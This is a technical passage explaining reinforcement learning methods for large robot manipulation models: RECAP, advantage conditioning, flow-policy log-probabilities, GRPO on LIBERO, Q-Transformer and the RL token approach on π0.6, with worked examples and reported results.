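Training started from a model that had already learned the task from demonstrations. The evaluation measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up by 50% |
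| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Doubled |

The failure rate roughly halved on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second. In a longer trial, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

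Another experiment tested whether practice can remove a specific fault. The starting model often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and after two rounds the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts under a strict rule that the collar must face up. According to the paper's main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The T-shirts and shorts task is better evidence that the robot can improve from its own attempts alone.

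Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives good actions more weight and largely ignores bad ones, produced a reasonably reliable but slow policy. PPO needed very small updates to stay stable and did much worse than RECAP. PPO was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it normally collects new data after every few updates, which is impractical with real robots.

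### Advantage conditioning and return conditioning

Decision Transformer also learns from good and bad attempts by adding a label to the input, but its label is the return of one recorded episode. If a robot tamps the coffee well and then drops the cup, both actions are labelled with a low return. A one-second advantage can still label the tamping as good.

The value function also combines information from different recordings. In the earlier graph, every recording from A ends at a dead end, half by way of C and half by way of D, while those from B go through C to the goal. Suppose that equally many recordings start at A and B. Two thirds of the recordings that pass through C reach the goal, so $V(C)=\tfrac23$, while $V(A)=V(D)=0$. With a one-step advantage:

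| Step | Advantage |
|---|---|
| A → C | $\tfrac23-0=\tfrac23$ |
| A → D | $0-0=0$ |
| C → goal | $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ |
| C → dead end | $0-\tfrac23=-\tfrac23$ |

Return conditioning fails in this case, but a policy that takes only the current state as input and always acts on a positive label goes from A to C to the goal, a route that appears in no recording.

This benefit depends on looking only a short way ahead. During pretraining on demonstrations, Amin and colleagues subtract $V(o_t)$ from the return of the whole remaining episode, because this requires evaluating the value function only once. In the graph, that calculation gives A → C an advantage of 0, so the benefit disappears.

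An advantage computed from one recording also does not remove luck within the time it covers. In the gambling example, the average reward was about −2.2, so the safe action and a winning gamble both have an advantage of about 3.2. A policy conditioned on positive advantages would still sometimes gamble, which using a Q-function would avoid. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could be better in principle, but found their simpler estimate very reliable. They did not test return conditioning on the same data, so their results do not measure how much the advantage label adds.

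### The probability of an action

RECAP does not require the probability of an action, but policy-gradient methods do. The humanoid controllers computed it from a Gaussian. For large robot models, how hard this probability is to compute depends on how the model represents actions.

If a model generates a chunk as $n$ discrete tokens, the log-probability is a sum:

$$\log\pi(y_{1:n}\mid o)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_j\mid y_{1:j-1},o).$$

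Each term in the sum comes from a softmax the model has already computed. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.18 and a log-probability of about −1.71. If the model predicts all tokens in parallel, the terms don't depend on earlier tokens, but the sum is just as easy to compute. Sampling from the softmax also makes the robot try different actions.

For a flow policy that turns noise $A^0$ into a chunk $A^1$ with velocity $v_\theta$, the exact log-probability density is

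$$\log\pi(A^1\mid o)=\log p_0(A^0)-\int_0^1\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o)\,d\tau,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the noise. The divergence $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$ measures how fast the flow spreads neighbouring values apart. If the flow squeezes an interval to half its width, the density there doubles.

For a π0 chunk of up to 900 numbers, the exact divergence is the sum of up to 900 derivatives, and the program must compute it at every integration step. Random estimates take less compute but are noisy. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result is also inaccurate when the policy takes only a few integration steps, and that the integration is deterministic, which leaves little room for exploration.

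### Adding noise to the flow

Chen and colleagues avoid the integral by adding noise at each integration step. The next value then comes from a Gaussian, and the log-probability of the whole path from noise to action is again a simple sum:

$$\log\pi(A^{0},\dots,A^{1}\mid o)=\log p_0(A^{0})+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\log\mathcal N\!\left(A^{\tau_{k+1}};\ \mu_k,\ \sigma_k^2\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of integration steps, $\mu_k$ is the mean value that step $k$ would reach and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the noise. In the earlier flow-matching example, one step went from 0.272 to 0.521. With added noise, it might reach 0.571 instead. If the robot then does better than expected, training increases the predicted velocity, which moves the step's mean closer to 0.571. PPO makes the same adjustment to a walking robot's joint targets, but here it is applied to the steps that generate a single action.

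They tested two versions. *Flow-Noise* uses a small extra network to learn how much noise to add, and discards it after training. *Flow-SDE* uses a fixed noise level and corrects the velocity so that, in theory, the finished actions keep their original distribution. It adds noise at only one randomly chosen step per action chunk, which made training about twice as fast as adding it at every step.

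Too little noise limits exploration and has made training unstable, while too much spoils the actions. Noise is especially damaging with a single integration step. Before reward training, π0 using one step succeeded in 63.8% of attempts on one LIBERO suite without noise, but in 9.4% with it.

Another workaround replaces the exact log-probability with a lower bound based on the flow-matching loss. Amin and colleagues used this bound in their PPO comparison. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which also fine-tunes π0, combines a PPO-style limit on updates with exploration over several steps and a group of Q-functions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO trains a flow policy's action expert only at the few integration times that the robot uses, whereas behaviour cloning covers the whole range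 from 0 to 1.

### Tokens and flow on LIBERO

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses discrete action tokens because they make sampling and policy gradients straightforward. It starts from a modified OpenVLA-OFT that outputs token probabilities instead of regressing real numbers. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without a value function. The robot makes several attempts from the same starting situation, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

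$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a successful attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in a failed one has an advantage of about −0.58. Like return conditioning, this method gives all actions in an attempt the same credit.

If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, so the program discards it. Li and colleagues also encouraged exploration by flattening the softmax during practice and by letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster than PPO usually allows. Each of the three changes raised success on the long LIBERO tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

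On one task, the demonstrations showed the robot grasping a can and carrying it to a pot. After training with reward, the robot sometimes pushed the can to the pot instead. The reward did not depend on how the robot moved the can, so the policy was free to find a different way.

Both groups tested on LIBERO, with average success rates in percent:

| Policy | Demonstrations | Before reward training | After |
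|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT with action tokens | 1 per task | 48.9 | 96.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with action tokens | 50 per task | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| π0 with Flow-Noise | 58 for three suites, 208 for the long tasks | 57.6 | 97.6 |
| π0.5 with Flow-Noise | 1 per task | 77.1 | 98.3 |

The final scores are too close to 100% to show which representation is better. The starting models also differ, as do the algorithms, since Chen and colleagues used PPO with a value function. The paper on RLinf, an open-source framework for this kind of training, reports that PPO consistently outperformed GRPO when training OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT on a different simulated benchmark. The LIBERO scores do show that a flow policy can learn from reward even though its probability is difficult to compute.

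Reward training helped less with new tasks than with those it covered. Training with Flow-SDE raised π0.5's success rate from 40.1% to 90.9% on ManiSkill, a set of 4,352 simulated combinations of objects, containers and scenes. The success rate rose from 26.4% to 49.3% in variations that training had not covered, such as new objects and starting positions. Chen and colleagues found no clear improvement on entirely different tasks in another benchmark. They conclude that reward mainly refined the robot's movements.

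Both methods train in simulation because they need too many attempts to train directly on a robot. Chen and colleagues name the large number of attempts as their method's main limitation.

### Q-Transformer: one action dimension at a time

A robot can also learn from reward by learning a Q-function and choosing the action with the highest value. Finding that action is easy with ten buttons on a game controller but hard with seven real-valued coordinates, because dividing each coordinate into 256 bins still leaves $256^7$ combinations to compare.

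Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Q-Transformer*, solve this by choosing one coordinate at a time. The transformer first outputs a value for each of the 256 bins of the first coordinate. The program selects the best bin and adds it to the input, then the transformer outputs 256 values for the second coordinate, and so on. Seven passes produce

$$7\times256=1{,}792$$

values in all.

This finds the best combination only if each value already assumes the best choice for the remaining coordinates. Suppose that a robot has to choose a hand position and a wrist angle:

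| | 0° | 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The best combination is left at 0°. But if the value of each position were the average over both angles, right would win with 0.65 against 0.5. Training therefore sets the target for the value of a position to the maximum over angles, 0.9 for left and 0.7 for right. For $d$ coordinates, the targets are

$$Q(s,a^{1:i})\leftarrow
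\begin{cases}
\max_{a^{i+1}}Q(s,a^{1:i+1}) & i<d,\\[2pt]
r+\gamma\max_{a'^1}Q(s',a'^1) & i=d,
\end{cases}$$

where $a^{1:i}$ are the first $i$ coordinates of the action and $s'$ is the next state. Only the last coordinate moves the calculation on to the next time step.

Chebotar and colleagues trained Q-Transformer on a large fixed dataset of human demonstrations and the robots' own attempts. It outperformed earlier offline reinforcement learning and imitation methods on a varied set of real manipulation tasks. Quantising the actions makes it manageable for Q-Transformer to find the one with the highest estimated value. This benefit is separate from representing several good actions or reusing a language model's vocabulary.

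The usual alternative for continuous actions is an *actor-critic* method. The critic is a Q-function that takes a complete real-valued action as input. A second network, the actor, outputs an action directly and learns to increase the critic's estimate by following its gradient. This needs no bins and only one pass through the actor. But following the gradient may find a good action near the current one and miss a better one further away. The actor can also learn to output actions whose value the critic overestimates.

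### The RL token

*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (Physical Intelligence, March 2026) describes a common weakness of large robot models, which may pick up a screwdriver easily but have much more trouble aligning it quickly with a tiny screw. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a small actor and critic on top of π0.6.

The RL token is a real-valued vector, not a discrete symbol, and it summarises what π0.6 has computed about the current scene. A small transformer takes all the vectors from the model's last layer, followed by one learned vector, and its output at that final position is the RL token. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original vectors from the token by minimising squared error. Because everything the decoder needs has to pass through this one vector, the token retains much of the useful information.

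After brief training on demonstrations of the task, Xu and colleagues freeze π0.6 and the network that produces the token. Only the actor and critic continue to learn. Both are small feed-forward networks with two or three layers, and they take the token and the robot's joint or hand position as input.

The actor outputs chunks of ten steps with 14 real numbers per step, or 140 in total. Choosing them one at a time from 256 bins, as Q-Transformer does, would require 140 forward passes and 35,840 Q-values for each fifth of a second of movement.

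The actor also receives the chunk $\tilde a$ that π0.6 proposes, and learns to improve it. Its loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2\right],$$

where $x$ is the actor's other input and $a$ is the chunk it outputs. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps them close to the proposal. Suppose that π0.6 proposes moving the hand by 2 mm, and the critic's estimate rises by 0.1 for every extra millimetre. With $\beta=0.05$, the loss is smallest at 3 mm.

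On its own, the Gaussian actor could not represent both ways round an obstacle. The flow policy chooses one when it generates the proposal, and the actor then adjusts the proposal. The program hides the proposal in half of the training examples so that the actor does not merely copy it.

Xu and colleagues used this method for the most delicate part of each task, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds, and let π0.6 do the rest. During training, a person decides when to switch, marks success or failure, and can take over to correct the robot. The four tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data.

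Success at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%. π0.6 was already fairly reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, but the new policy completed the delicate part up to three times as fast. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. π0.6 would approach the port, back off and try again, whereas the new policy pushed the plug in smoothly or wiggled it while pressing, which no demonstrator had done.

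On the Ethernet task, two reinforcement learning methods that choose one action at a time failed to learn. The delicate part of the task lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, with a reward only at the end. Choosing actions in chunks of ten leaves the critic only 25 to 100 decisions to link to that reward. Retraining π0.6 on the human corrections succeeded about as often as the chunked method but performed the task much more slowly, and so did a method that only selects the starting noise for π0.6.

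Removing the penalty for deviating from the proposal hurt performance most. Replacing the RL token with features from a standard image network halved throughput, which is good evidence that the robot model's own description of the scene is useful. The test of single-step actions is less clear because the researchers also had to remove the RL token, since π0.6 was too slow to run 50 times a second.
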